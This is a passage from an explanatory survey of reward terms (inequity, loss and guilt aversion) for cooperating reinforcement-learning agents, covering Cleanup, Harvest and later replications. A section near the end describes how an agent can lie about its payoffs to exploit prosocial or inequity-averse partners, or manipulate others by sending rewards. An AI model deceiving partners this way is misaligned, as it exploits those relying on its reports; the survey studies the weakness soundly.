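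Letting the players move in turn changes this. If the second player has a β above 0.4 and sees the first player's move, it will copy that move, so even a selfish first player cooperates, to get 3 instead of 1. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which people who moved first cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously.

### How one envious agent can police a group

Envy does little good in these small games because the envious player can only accept being behind or defect as well. If players can punish one another, envy can keep a group cooperating.

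Fehr and Schmidt show this with a game in which each player divides some money between a private account and a common pot. Each player receives a fixed amount, less than a dollar, for every dollar in the pot. With four players and a payment of 40 cents each, a contributor loses 60 cents on every dollar while the group gains 60. In the experiments they surveyed, 73% of people contributed nothing in the final round. When Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let people pay to reduce one another's earnings afterwards, about 80% contributed everything. If all the players were selfish, this option should have made no difference, because none of them would pay to punish anyone in the last round.

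An envious player does have a reason to pay. Suppose taking 1 from a free rider costs the punisher c. The gap to the free rider shrinks by 1 − c, but the punisher also falls c further behind each of the other contributors. Punishing is worthwhile overall if

c < α / ((n − 1)(1 + α)).

For a player with α = 4 in a group of four, c must be below about 0.27. One such player is enough to sustain full contribution by everyone, even if all the others are selfish, provided that player also has enough guilt not to free ride. Strong envy therefore makes cooperation easier when somebody can punish, although it makes cooperation harder when nobody can.

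Fining another agent in Cleanup and Harvest takes far fewer points than this condition allows. An agent loses 1 point to impose a fine of 50, so c is 0.02, and in a group of five any α above about 0.09 would meet the condition. However, the game with punishment still has an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt argue that people would settle on full contribution because it is the obvious outcome to aim for, but that argument doesn't apply to agents that start from random behaviour.

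### Comparing agents over time

The formula takes one payoff per player, but agents in a video game collect rewards at different times. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another at step 11, comparing their rewards at each step would show inequality twice, though both have done equally well. Comparing their total rewards at the end of the episode would measure inequality correctly, but too late for an agent to connect the result with anything it did.

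Hughes and colleagues solved this with reward traces. A trace is a running sum of an agent's rewards in which old rewards fade:

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t).

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's material payoff at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a constant that sets how quickly the trace fades. At every step, the agent then receives its own material payoff minus the Fehr–Schmidt penalties, with traces in place of payoffs:

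uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

Suppose a trace keeps 95% of its value each step. After step 11 in the example, the two traces are 0.95 and 1, so the agents count as nearly equal. After a hundred steps, an apple adds less than 0.01 to the trace. The penalty therefore compares how agents have been doing lately, not how much they have collected over the episode. (It also requires each agent to see everyone's trace, an assumption that later work tries to drop.)

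The penalty applies again at every step while the gap lasts, so small weights have a much larger effect than their size suggests. For example, if 95% of each trace again carries over to the next step, an agent that starts level with the others and eats one apple while they eat nothing has a lead of 1, then 0.95, then 0.9025, and so on, which adds up to 20. At β = 0.05, the total penalty is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so guilt cancels the whole value of the apple (a little less with discounting). A β of 0.05 would have no effect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the threshold is 0.4. With traces, it acts more like a β of 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out because a person with that much guilt would throw money away.

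The same multiplication applies to envy. At α = 5 in a group of five, one rival's one-apple lead lowers an agent's total reward by 5/4 × 20 = 25. Hughes and colleagues took the form of the penalty from people, but the values that worked best for them were much larger than human ones on this rough scale. Their β of 0.05 is about three times the human average that Nunnari and Pozzi found, and their α of 5 is about two hundred times the average.

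### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues first checked that the penalties had the intended effects, using small games for two agents in separate rooms. An agent with guilt pressed a button that sent its uneaten apples to its neighbour, although this could only lower its own material payoff. An agent with envy pressed a button that removed the remaining apples of a neighbour who had started with twice as many, although it gained no apples itself. Selfish agents had no reason to press either button and behaved accordingly.

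The main experiments put five agents in Cleanup or Harvest. Each agent learned separately with an actor-critic method, in which one part of a neural network chooses actions and another estimates the expected return. Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately and varied how many of the five agents had the term in their reward. They measured the group's return, how equally it was shared, the waste cleared in Cleanup and the apples eaten in Harvest.

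In Cleanup, selfish agents failed to keep the river clean. When all five agents had a guilt term in their rewards, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. An envy term did not help. The guilt term only worked when most of the group had it, since selfish agents could exploit the few guilty ones.

In Harvest the results were reversed. Guilt in all five agents brought a small improvement. Envy brought a much larger one, even when only one of the five agents was envious. Envious agents fined those that pulled ahead by stripping the trees, and the fined agents learned to hold back. The apples lasted longer and the group ate more of them, but the fines cancelled a large part of the gain, so the return was lower than the number of apples eaten. Hughes and colleagues themselves call the result grossly inefficient.

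Envious agents may fine so readily because a small lead is enough to make firing worthwhile. With the numbers from the illustration, firing takes 1 from an agent's own reward and puts it one point further behind up to three others, at a penalty of 25 each, for a total loss of at most 76. Wiping out the target's lead removes a penalty of 25 for each apple of that lead, so firing leaves the agent better off once the target is a little more than three apples ahead. The fine still takes 50 from the target, although only the part that closes the gap reduces the firing agent's envy. The calculation is the same whether the target was harming the orchard or had just found a good spot.

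In another test, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty. Guilt then stopped helping in Cleanup, and envy stopped helping in Harvest. A delayed penalty adds up to roughly the same amount over an episode, so the long-run value of each policy can't have changed much. This suggests that the term works largely by giving an agent a timely signal that its behaviour is harming the group.

### Why each term suits one world

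Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what an agent can do to reduce its penalty. A guilty agent in Cleanup is ahead because it has been eating apples. The quickest way for it to shrink its lead is to clean the river, which makes apples grow for the others, and it soon learns this by trial and error. An envious agent can fine those who eat, but being fined for eating doesn't teach an agent to clean.

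In Harvest, whether a guilty agent is ahead depends on the arrangement of apples around it, which changes quickly, so its penalty is only weakly related to whether it has just taken an apple it should have left. A fine from an envious agent, by contrast, reaches the over-harvester when and where it over-harvests.

They back this up with a simplified model of the short run, in which a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount d. Guilt of strength g reduces a defector's reward by g times its lead over the group's average. If x of the N players cooperate, the defector's reward is

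d − g × (d − c) × x/N.

With c = 1, d = 2, N = 5 and g = 2, that is 2 − 0.4x. Defecting is worth 2 when nobody cooperates, 1.2 when two do and 0.8 when three do. Cooperating becomes better only once about half the group already cooperates. This is the Stag Hunt again in a larger group, and it fits the finding that guilt needs most of the population.

Early behaviour then determines which outcome the agents reach. In Cleanup, several agents learn to cooperate early in training, and guilt can keep them cooperating. In Harvest, agents first learn to grab apples, so guilt has little cooperation to sustain, but an envious agent has many others to fine. The model for envy depends on fines falling mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: in Harvest, the behaviour that helps an agent avoid the enforcer may itself be cooperative, and enforcers avoid fining one another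 because they might be fined in return. Both reasons are plausible, but neither follows from the formula, which gives an envious agent an incentive to reduce the rewards of anyone ahead of it.

The paper lists several limits of its method. Guilty agents are easy to exploit. The agents judge fairness by past rewards instead of expected ones, which can mislead them when luck plays a large part. A designer also has to choose how many agents get each term, which is harder in games where the agents' positions differ.

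### Later tests

Other researchers have since used these agents as a baseline, mostly with worse results. These comparisons come from papers proposing rival methods, so the baseline may have been tuned less carefully, but several of the failures can be traced to the formula.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, ten times for each method. With inequity aversion, both agents cleaned in three of the ten runs. In a harder version, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both cleaned in two runs. One agent did the cleaning in most of the other runs. In the harder version, the pair collected 0.14 apples per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish agents, and shared them more equally, with an equality score of 0.60 instead of 0.34. The total amount of cleaning hardly changed. The penalty evened out the rewards mainly because the free rider left more apples for the cleaner.

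In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair got 0.43 apples per step, compared with 0.49 for the selfish pair. Wei and colleagues used only one random seed, so the size of the difference means little. The equality scores are more informative, since selfish agents already scored 0.99. Two agents that strip an orchard together end up equally well off, so a penalty on inequality gives them no reason to stop. The penalty can help in Harvest only when some agents strip the trees faster than others.

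Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave Hughes and colleagues' agent a newer learning algorithm and retuned its weights. In Clean Up, a strong penalty on being ahead made the agents harvest nothing in any of the trial runs. This matches the illustration, in which agents stop eating once the total guilt from an apple exceeds its value. Tuning therefore led to a weak penalty. Mohamed and colleagues blame the trace, because an agent that has just eaten appears to be far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

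They got better results by adding a forecast of what each agent would earn and having agents estimate one another's rewards instead of seeing them. All five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The total was about 12% below that of their most productive group, in which the poorest agent earned nothing. So inequity aversion can produce the intended even division with a moderate loss in the total. But the forecast worked only when agents could see the whole map. When each saw just a window of 15 by 15 squares, as in the original experiments, the forecasts showed gaps that did not exist, and cooperation collapsed.

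Their results for Commons Harvest contradict the original finding more directly. Seven inequity-averse agents ended with an average group total of −1,935, because they almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. At 51 points per hit, that is about 38 hits, plus however many it took to cancel the apples they ate. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to envy, because agents that can see at every step that they are behind have a constant reason to fire. Agents with a weaker penalty for being behind kept harvesting. The two studies differ in map, group size, learning algorithm and weights, so it isn't clear which difference made the agents harm one another instead of policing usefully. This uncertainty is a problem for designers, because a term that protects an orchard in one setting can ruin the group in another. Larger groups also did worse with inequity aversion, which Mohamed and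 colleagues attribute to each agent having more rivals to fall behind.

All these experiments treat the agents as equals, so a gap in rewards usually reflects a difference in behaviour. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, made the agents unequal in a ten-agent Harvest, where apples were worth 0.5 to five agents and 1.5 to the other five. Inequity aversion heavily penalised the agents with low rewards for a gap they could not close, and they stopped moving. The others collected the remaining apples. Judged only by how long the apples lasted, this would count as a success. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) also reports poor results for inequity aversion, both in Cleanup and in a Harvest where two of the four agents start further from the apples.

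Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent with its own record. They rescale its trace so that its lowest value so far counts as 0 and its highest as 1, and apply the penalties to the rescaled traces. In their example, one of two prisoners serves five extra years whatever happens. If that prisoner exploits a cooperative partner, the exploiter gets 5 years in total and the partner gets 3. The exploiter looks like the victim on the raw numbers, but after rescaling the exploiter has 1 and the partner 0. Demir and colleagues also made two other changes, one of which lets a designer set stronger penalties for agents with more influence. Together, the three changes led both kinds of agent in Harvest to cooperate actively and fire less.

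The rescaling also changes what counts as fair, because two agents are now equal if each is doing well by its own standards, even if one earns three times as much as the other. An agent's scale depends on the rewards it has had, so one that has only ever found a few apples may count as doing well when it finds another.

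## Weighting losses and harm more heavily than gains

A designer can also make agents count bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. Researchers who do this use the names "loss aversion" and "guilt" for three different reward terms, one of which does not involve other agents.

Loss aversion in its original sense concerns only an agent's own payoff x. The agent compares x with a reference point r and counts a shortfall k times as heavily as an equal gain, with k above 1:

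v(x) = x − r if x ≥ r, and v(x) = −k(r − x) if x < r.

Some authors use the same name for penalizing an agent more for being behind another agent than for being ahead. This is the inequality penalty from the previous section with the envy weight α larger than the guilt weight β.

Guilt aversion is a penalty for harm that an agent believes it has caused. If agent i believes that agent j expected a payoff of eⱼ, and h is the weight on harm, its reward is

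xᵢ − h × max(eⱼ − xⱼ, 0).

This differs from the guilt weight β, because an agent can let another down without ending up ahead of it.

The three terms can push the same decision in opposite directions. For example, a Stag Hunt might give each agent a reward of 4 for hunting the stag together, 3 for hunting a hare whatever its partner does, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. If p is the probability that its partner hunts the stag, an agent with none of these terms hunts it too when 4p ≥ 3, or p ≥ 3/4.

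| Term | Example | Trust needed to hunt the stag |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3/4 (75%) |
| Loss aversion | k = 2, reference point 3 | 6/7 (86%) |
| Heavier weight on being behind | α = 0.5, β = 0 | 9/11 (82%) |
| Guilt aversion | h = 0.5, a stag-hunting partner expects 4 | 1/2 (50%) |

Loss aversion and envy make a failed stag hunt worse for the agent that tried it. Guilt aversion instead makes it worse to hunt a hare while the partner hunts the stag.

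### How the reference point changes loss aversion

The 6/7 in the table depends on the reference point. If the agent takes the safe payoff of 3 as its reference, a hare is worth 0, a joint stag hunt is a gain of 1, and a failed one is a loss of 3 that counts as 6. Hunting the stag is worthwhile if p − 6(1 − p) ≥ 0, so p must be at least 6/7. If the reference is 4, the hare is a loss of 1 and the failed hunt a loss of 4. Both losses count double, so the threshold is 3/4, as it would be without the doubling. With a reference of 0 there are no losses and the threshold is also 3/4, which is the lowest that any reference point gives.

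A learning agent's reference might be a running average of its own payoffs. Two agents that have been hunting hares then have a reference of 3, the value at which trust is hardest. Two agents that have been hunting stags have a reference of 4, at which loss aversion makes no difference. The loss-aversion term therefore makes the worse equilibrium harder to leave without making the better one more secure.

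A plain dislike of risk has a similar effect without any reference point. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from its expected payoff must be more confident that its partner will hunt the stag before it does so itself. Subtracting half a standard deviation raises the threshold in this game from 75% to 90%. They suggest leaving the reward unchanged and making the agent learn more slowly from its stag hunts while its partner is erratic. Their experiments are hard to interpret because the paper calls the same setting risk-averse in one place and risk-seeking in another.

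Loss aversion can help when the feared loss comes from aggression. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which two drivers who both swerve get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1, and if neither does, they crash and get −10 each. A neutral driver goes straight only if it is at least 90% sure that the other will swerve. A driver that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (k = 2), with a reference of 0, has to be about 95% sure. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, this lowers the chance of a crash from 1% to about 0.3%. Here too, the effect disappears if the agent is used to winning and has a reference of 1.

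Loss aversion discourages actions that could go badly for the agent itself, whether that means trusting a partner or attacking a rival. It doesn't discourage an attack that endangers only the victim. It also doesn't change the agent's choice in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because it never changes which of two guaranteed payoffs is higher.

Some researchers use the full value function from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of how people judge risks. It raises the size of each gain or loss to a power, typically 0.88, so a loss ten times as large feels less than ten times as bad. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of models of shared resources, says that people then treat a conservation rule that cuts their catch as a sure loss, and take risks to avoid it. Suppose an agent used to a catch of 10 can accept a certain cut of 2 or carry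 on with a 20% chance of losing everything. The average loss is 2 in both cases. Leaving out the weight k, which multiplies both losses equally, the certain cut counts as 2^0.88 = 1.84 and the gamble as 0.2 × 10^0.88 = 1.52, so the agent carries on. It would still carry on if the risk of losing everything rose to about 24%. A designer who copies the whole human value function to make agents careful could therefore get agents that gamble with the shared resource.

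Loss aversion can also make agents withdraw from one another. In *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games*, Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues (2024) trained agents with prospect-theory preferences on a network. Each agent's reward depended on its own action and a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions. More loss-averse agents acted more conservatively and were more inclined to isolate themselves.

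### Guilt and expectations

The formula for guilt aversion comes from economics. In *Guilt in Games*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) define how far a player is let down as the amount by which its payoff falls short of what it expected before play began. Another player's guilt is the part of that shortfall that this other player could have prevented, multiplied by a weight.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players expect to cooperate and get 3 each. A player who defects gains 2 but leaves its partner with 3 less than expected, so cooperation is stable if h, the weight a player puts on letting its partner down, is at least 2/3. If both expect to defect, each expects 1 and gets 1, so nobody is let down and defection is stable however large h is. Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved more generally that, in games without chance events, strong enough guilt can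 support any outcome that cannot be changed without making someone worse off. They also proved that when players in these games move simultaneously, guilt never removes an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

Guilt protects agents only to the extent that they expect to be treated well. Once an agent has learned to expect nothing, others can give it nothing without feeling guilt. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to protect the members of a group.

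When outcomes depend on chance, guilt can also lead an agent to choose the worse option for someone else. In one of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Ann chooses for Bob between a certain 5 dollars and a gamble that pays him 0 or 12 with equal probability. If Bob expects her to choose the gamble, he expects 6 dollars on average. With the gamble, he gets 6 dollars less than he expected half the time, an average shortfall of 3 dollars, while the safe option leaves him 1 dollar short. Ann's guilt depends on these shortfalls and isn't reduced when Bob gets more than he expected. She gains nothing either way, so any amount of guilt makes her choose the safe option, although the gamble is worth more to Bob on average.

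The weight needed to prevent harm also depends on whether agents dislike causing it or being blamed for it. Suppose Ann and Bob can each steal 2 dollars from Cleo, who sees only that her money is gone. If they dislike harming her, a weight above 1 is enough to stop them both. If they dislike only being blamed, a weight of 2 may be needed, because Cleo cannot tell who stole and at least one of them will get no more than half the blame.

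Guilt towards a partner can harm third parties. *Emotions matter for policy-making* (Ferrario and Manzoni, 2022) models two firms that keep prices high by tacit agreement and feel guilty about undercutting each other, but not about overcharging customers. Without guilt, the agreement holds if each firm values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. With a guilt weight of 0.5, it holds if each firm values next period's profit at least a third as much, and with a weight of 1 it always holds. Guilt also means that a regulator needs larger fines to break up the agreement.

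### Five studies with learning agents

There is much less experimental evidence on loss and guilt terms than on shared rewards or inequality penalties. Several groups, including Wei and colleagues, have retested the inequality penalty in Cleanup or Harvest, but none of the five main studies of loss and guilt used either world. Most experiments in those five studies had just two agents, and two of the studies do not test what their titles suggest.

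One of these is Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They call their method "status-quo loss", but "loss" here has its machine-learning meaning of a quantity that training minimises. At each step the agent imagines that both players repeat their last actions for κ more steps, where κ is a random number from 1 to 10. It then learns partly from the imagined return

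(1 − γ^κ)/(1 − γ) × last reward + γ^κ × actual return from then on.

With their discount factor of 0.96 and κ = 10, the last reward counts about 8.4 times. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and an agent that cooperates with a defector gets −3. An exploited agent's imagined loss is therefore about 25, and it soon defects as well. Exploitation no longer lasts long enough to benefit the exploiter, so the remaining comparison is between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

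Over 20 runs, these agents averaged about −1.0 per round, compared with −2.0 for selfish learners and −1.2 for agents that anticipate how their opponent will learn. They also cooperated in the Coin Game, where taking a coin of the other agent's colour earns 1 point and takes 2 from the other agent. In that game, each agent chose between a cooperative and a selfish policy extracted beforehand. But an agent trained with a partner that always cooperated learned to defect every time. The method changes how agents learn to cooperate without giving them any concern for their partner.

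Waldner and colleagues tested loss aversion in its original sense. They paired ordinary Q-learners, representing AI systems, with players representing people, who used the prospect-theory value function with k = 2.25. Some of these players learned, while others knew the payoffs from the start. The reference point moved during play, following the player's own past payoffs, its opponent's past payoffs, or the value it expected from its position. Each run lasted 50,000 steps.

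In the one-off Stag Hunt, pairs of ordinary learners did not settle on hunting the stag under any setting. Pairs of prospect-theory learners did so with two of the three reference points, and hunted it about half the time with the third. The prospect-theory learners also kept track of what their opponent was likely to do, which the ordinary learners did not. This is a more plausible explanation for the difference than loss aversion, because the value function changed at most about 0.4% of the learners' choices in this game. The result is therefore only weak evidence that loss aversion helps agents trust each other, and does little to contradict the calculation above.

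The players that knew the payoffs always hunted the stag with each other and always crashed in Chicken. This follows from their decision rule, in which each player assumes the other will give the best reply to whatever it does. In Chicken, both go straight because each expects the other to swerve. When Chicken players could remember the last two rounds, the value function changed more than 7% of choices in some pairings, but neither kind of learner had a clear advantage.

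*Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) uses "loss aversion" to mean the envy weight α, with β set to 0. Two Q-learners repeatedly play the Battle of the Exes, in which one spot holds a high reward and another a low one, and both agents get nothing if they go to the same spot. The fair solution is to take turns at the high reward. In one version, each agent commits to a spot at the start, and in the other, it can change direction on the way.

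Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla ran 100 pairs of agents for 10,000 episodes each. They measured fairness by dividing the number of high rewards won by the less successful agent by the number won by its partner. Raising α, the weight on envy, from 0 to 0.5 moved fairness towards 1 in both versions. Without envy, agents in the simpler version reliably took turns only with a very high discount factor and more than 100,000 episodes, whereas people need about 25.

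The comparison uses the sum of each agent's last two rewards, which was important for the result. Suppose the spots are worth 4 and 1. An agent that always gets the low reward is 6 behind over two episodes, so with α = 0.5 its reward is 1 − 3 = −2, and it does better to contest the high spot even if both agents then get nothing. If the agents take turns, each gets 5 over any two episodes and neither is penalised. Comparing single episodes would penalise this fair solution every time. The penalty for falling behind may also explain why some pairs in the study deadlocked, with both agents going for the same spot until the end. The paper is a short conference abstract that gives its main results as plots, with little detail about how often this happened.

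*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) tested guilt aversion in the strict sense. Each agent estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. It uses both estimates to work out the payoff the partner expects, and it loses reward if the partner gets less.

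In Nguyen and colleagues' grid version of the Stag Hunt, each agent gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt the hare. If only one hunts the hare, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They showed that guilt removes the hare equilibrium if the partner's expectations are high enough. The guilt weight must be above 2 when the partner expects 3 or more, and above 4 when it expects 2.5. When it expects 2 or less, no weight is enough. This doesn't contradict Battigalli and Dufwenberg's theorem, because Nguyen and colleagues hold expectations fixed. Once two hare hunters correctly expect 2, they feel no guilt and the equilibrium returns. So the guilt term can help agents reach the stag while their expectations are still high, but not after they have learned to expect 2 or less.

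In the experiments, selfish agents failed to learn to hunt the stag together. When agents started near the stag, guilt aversion and inequity aversion worked about equally well. When they started near the hares, guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster than inequity-averse ones, and fastest if they kept updating their estimate of what their partner expected. In a larger world, including a version with four agents, guilt also helped agents discover sooner how to attack a dangerous beast together. After each episode, the agents were told whether each policy counted as cooperative, which helped them a good deal. The guilt weight in the simplest game was 200, so large that an expectation only 0.1 above the hare payoff of 20 removed the hare equilibrium.

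Guilt takes less effort when an agent does not check what others feel. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) compares guilt with and without this check in simulated populations. It finds that agents who skip the check are easier to exploit, though their kind of guilt can survive where guilt-prone agents cluster together.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the right weight from human data instead of choosing it by hand. They used records of 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well, and regularly rated their happiness. The weight is how much more a person's happiness dropped after a partner's bad result when the person, rather than the partner, had made the choice. It came to 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39 (p = 0.44), so the data are compatible with no guilt. The weight is also in points on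 a 100-point happiness scale, and the data give no reason to think it should carry over to payoffs.

Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. When an agent chose the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average, the agent lost the shortfall times the weight.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
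| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 45.9% | 18.4 |

People chose the safe option 48.4% of the time, and Mehta and Shah take the close match at a weight of 1.118 as support for setting the weight from human data. But safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, and Mehta and Shah tested no weight above 1.118, so a larger one might have matched people better. They also trained each setting with only one random seed.

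The total return fell as guilt rose. The paper does not specify whether the totals include the penalty, so the penalty itself may account for part of the fall. Some real loss is likely, for the same reason as in Ann's choice for Bob. A typical lottery paid 15 above or below its average, so the average shortfall was 7.5 and the average penalty, at a weight of 1.118, was about 8.4. An agent with that weight would therefore turn down a lottery that paid it and its partner each 8 more on average than the safe payoff.

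## How an agent can tell how others are doing

Every other-regarding term needs a measure of how the other agents are doing. In a simulation, the experimenter can copy each agent's reward to the others, because all the rewards are in the same program. This doesn't work for agents from different makers. A car maker, for example, has no reason to publish the reward that guides its cars, and nobody can see it by watching them drive. A company that trains all its agents together can still supply these measures in its own simulator, but agents that keep learning alongside other makers' agents have to get them another way.

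### Missing, wrong and false figures

A prosocial agent that treats missing figures for others' rewards as zero becomes selfish, because w times zero is zero. An inequity-averse agent that does the same will calculate that it is ahead of everyone whenever it earns anything. With reward traces, even a small guilt weight might then stop it eating altogether.

An agent with accurate figures for others' rewards can also misjudge how they are doing if the rewards are on different scales. Demir and colleagues also trained agents with a social value orientation, a target ratio between their own rewards and the others', in the version of Harvest where apples were worth more to some agents than to others. The low-reward and high-reward agents fired about equally often, but the low-reward agents aimed at the high-reward ones. A hit removed the target for 25 steps, which narrowed the gap in rewards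 whether or not the target had done any harm.

Demir and colleagues also dropped the assumption that every agent sees everyone's rewards. Each agent reads the rewards of the agents it can see and copies the rest from whichever visible agent has the most recent figures. Groups using this scheme did about as well as fully informed ones, but the scheme relies on every agent passing on honest figures.

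An agent can gain by lying about its payoffs. If it multiplies them by m in its reports, a partner with a prosocial weight of w acts as if the weight were m × w. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents with w = 1/2 are effectively playing Chicken, and nothing determines which of them cooperates. If one overstates its payoffs by half, the other's effective weight rises to 3/4, above the 2/3 threshold for cooperating whatever the partner does. The liar then defects and gets 5, while its partner cooperates and gets 0.

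An agent that wants to mislead an inequity-averse partner does better to under-report its payoffs. Subtracting 10 from every reported payoff has no effect on a partner with a linear prosocial term, which responds only to the difference its actions make. But an inequity-averse partner loses reward for seeming to be ahead. In Harvest, the same lie would protect an agent that strips the trees from fines by neighbours that lose reward for being behind.

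Others can still mislead an agent that infers their payoffs from behaviour instead of reports. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that watches several people work, infers what each of them wants, and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. A person can gain by acting as if they liked or disliked something more than they do, and a computer can quickly find the most effective exaggeration. But exaggerating also makes the results of the person's own work worse for them. Fickinger and colleagues proved that honesty is always best if people care enough about those direct results compared with what the robot does later. In a small voting example, the share of preferences for which lying helps fell from 1/3 to 1/9 when the two were given equal importance.

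*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that ruling out strategic lies entirely can greatly reduce people's welfare. It considers k people who compare an AI system's outputs, and a training method that tries to maximise their average welfare. In the worst case, one person who lies strategically can reduce that welfare to almost nothing. But any method under which lying never pays may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare, or a tenth with ten people. Such a method must either follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Under extra assumptions, using the median of people's estimated preferences comes close to both removing the incentive to lie and maximising welfare, because someone above the median can't move it by exaggerating. These results are about human raters, but a reward that adds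 up reported payoffs is also vulnerable to strategic lies.

Artificial agents may lie less often than people. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had language-model agents report their preferences to a central procedure that matched them with partners or places. The agents were truthful much more often than people in comparable experiments. But one procedure under which lying never helps an agent did not always produce more truthful reports than another under which it sometimes does, so a designer can't predict from the incentives alone when agents will be honest.

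Agents that can send each other rewards can also use them to manipulate. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) lets each agent learn to send rewards directly to others, but leaves open how to stop an agent from exploiting others this way. *PIMbot* (2023) describes such an attack among robots, which works because the robots that receive rewards do not check them.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

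An agent can estimate what it would have earned in another's place instead of relying on reports of how the other is doing. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), an agent uses its own past experience to estimate the value of the situation it would face if it swapped places with another. *EMOTE* (2023) also uses the agent's own value estimates to infer another's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues combined this idea with the standard other-regarding terms and called the result self-referenced social preferences.

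During training, each agent receives what every other agent observes and does, but only its own reward. It then goes through four steps:

1. It fits a model fᵢ that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It also keeps a store of its own rewarded moments, so that an agent that has taken up cleaning does not forget what an apple is worth.
2. It applies the same model to agent j's experience. The estimate of j's reward is fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′), where oⱼ and oⱼ′ are j's observations before and after its action aⱼ. If eating an apple earned the agent 1, it credits j with about 1 for eating one. This works because every observation is centred on the agent that makes it.
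3. It adds the estimates up in a reward trace for each agent. In some versions it also adds a forecast, the future reward it would expect if it were in j's position.
4. It puts the results into an ordinary other-regarding term, which stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the model learns.

The term can be added to the reward, as in the earlier experiments, or to the policy update, where a learning algorithm makes an action more likely if things went better than expected afterwards. In the policy update, the agent adds a weighted average of how much better than expected things went for the others, judged by its own model and value estimates. If an agent strips a patch of apples, its neighbours' positions lose value and that action becomes less likely, though the agent's own reward stays the same. This version does not maximise any fixed reward, so a designer cannot find its equilibria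 by working out a new payoff table, as they can with a prosocial weight.

### What the estimates achieved

Mohamed and colleagues tested the method in the games Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Escape Room. In the five-agent version of Escape Room, each agent can stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and each agent standing there gains 10. The best possible total is therefore 17, with two agents gaining 10 each and three losing 1 each.

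The table gives the average total per episode over eight training runs and, in brackets, the return of the worst-off agent. "Benevolent" agents gain when the others' average rises.

| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (0.6) |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 15.7 (−1) | 1,286 (83) | 416 (8.5) |
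| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and forecast in the reward | 17.0 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0.3) |

Agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards collected more reward in total than those that saw the true rewards, and their poorest agent received more than twice as much. The forecast probably explains the difference, since the agents with true rewards didn't have one, and removing it from the others cut their total by about half.

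In Commons Harvest, groups using true rewards collected clearly more in total than groups using estimates. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657 points, and agents with a social value orientation 744, compared with 416 for the best group using estimates. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak reward model, which relied on image features learned for another purpose and was dominated by the 50-point fine. But one agent collected about 560 of the benevolent group's 657 points. In every group in the table that cared about others, the poorest agent ended up with less than the poorest selfish agent, so by that measure concern for others made the group no safer in this game. The highest score for a poorest agent, 31, was in a control group whose agents ignored the others and only had their own rewards rescaled.

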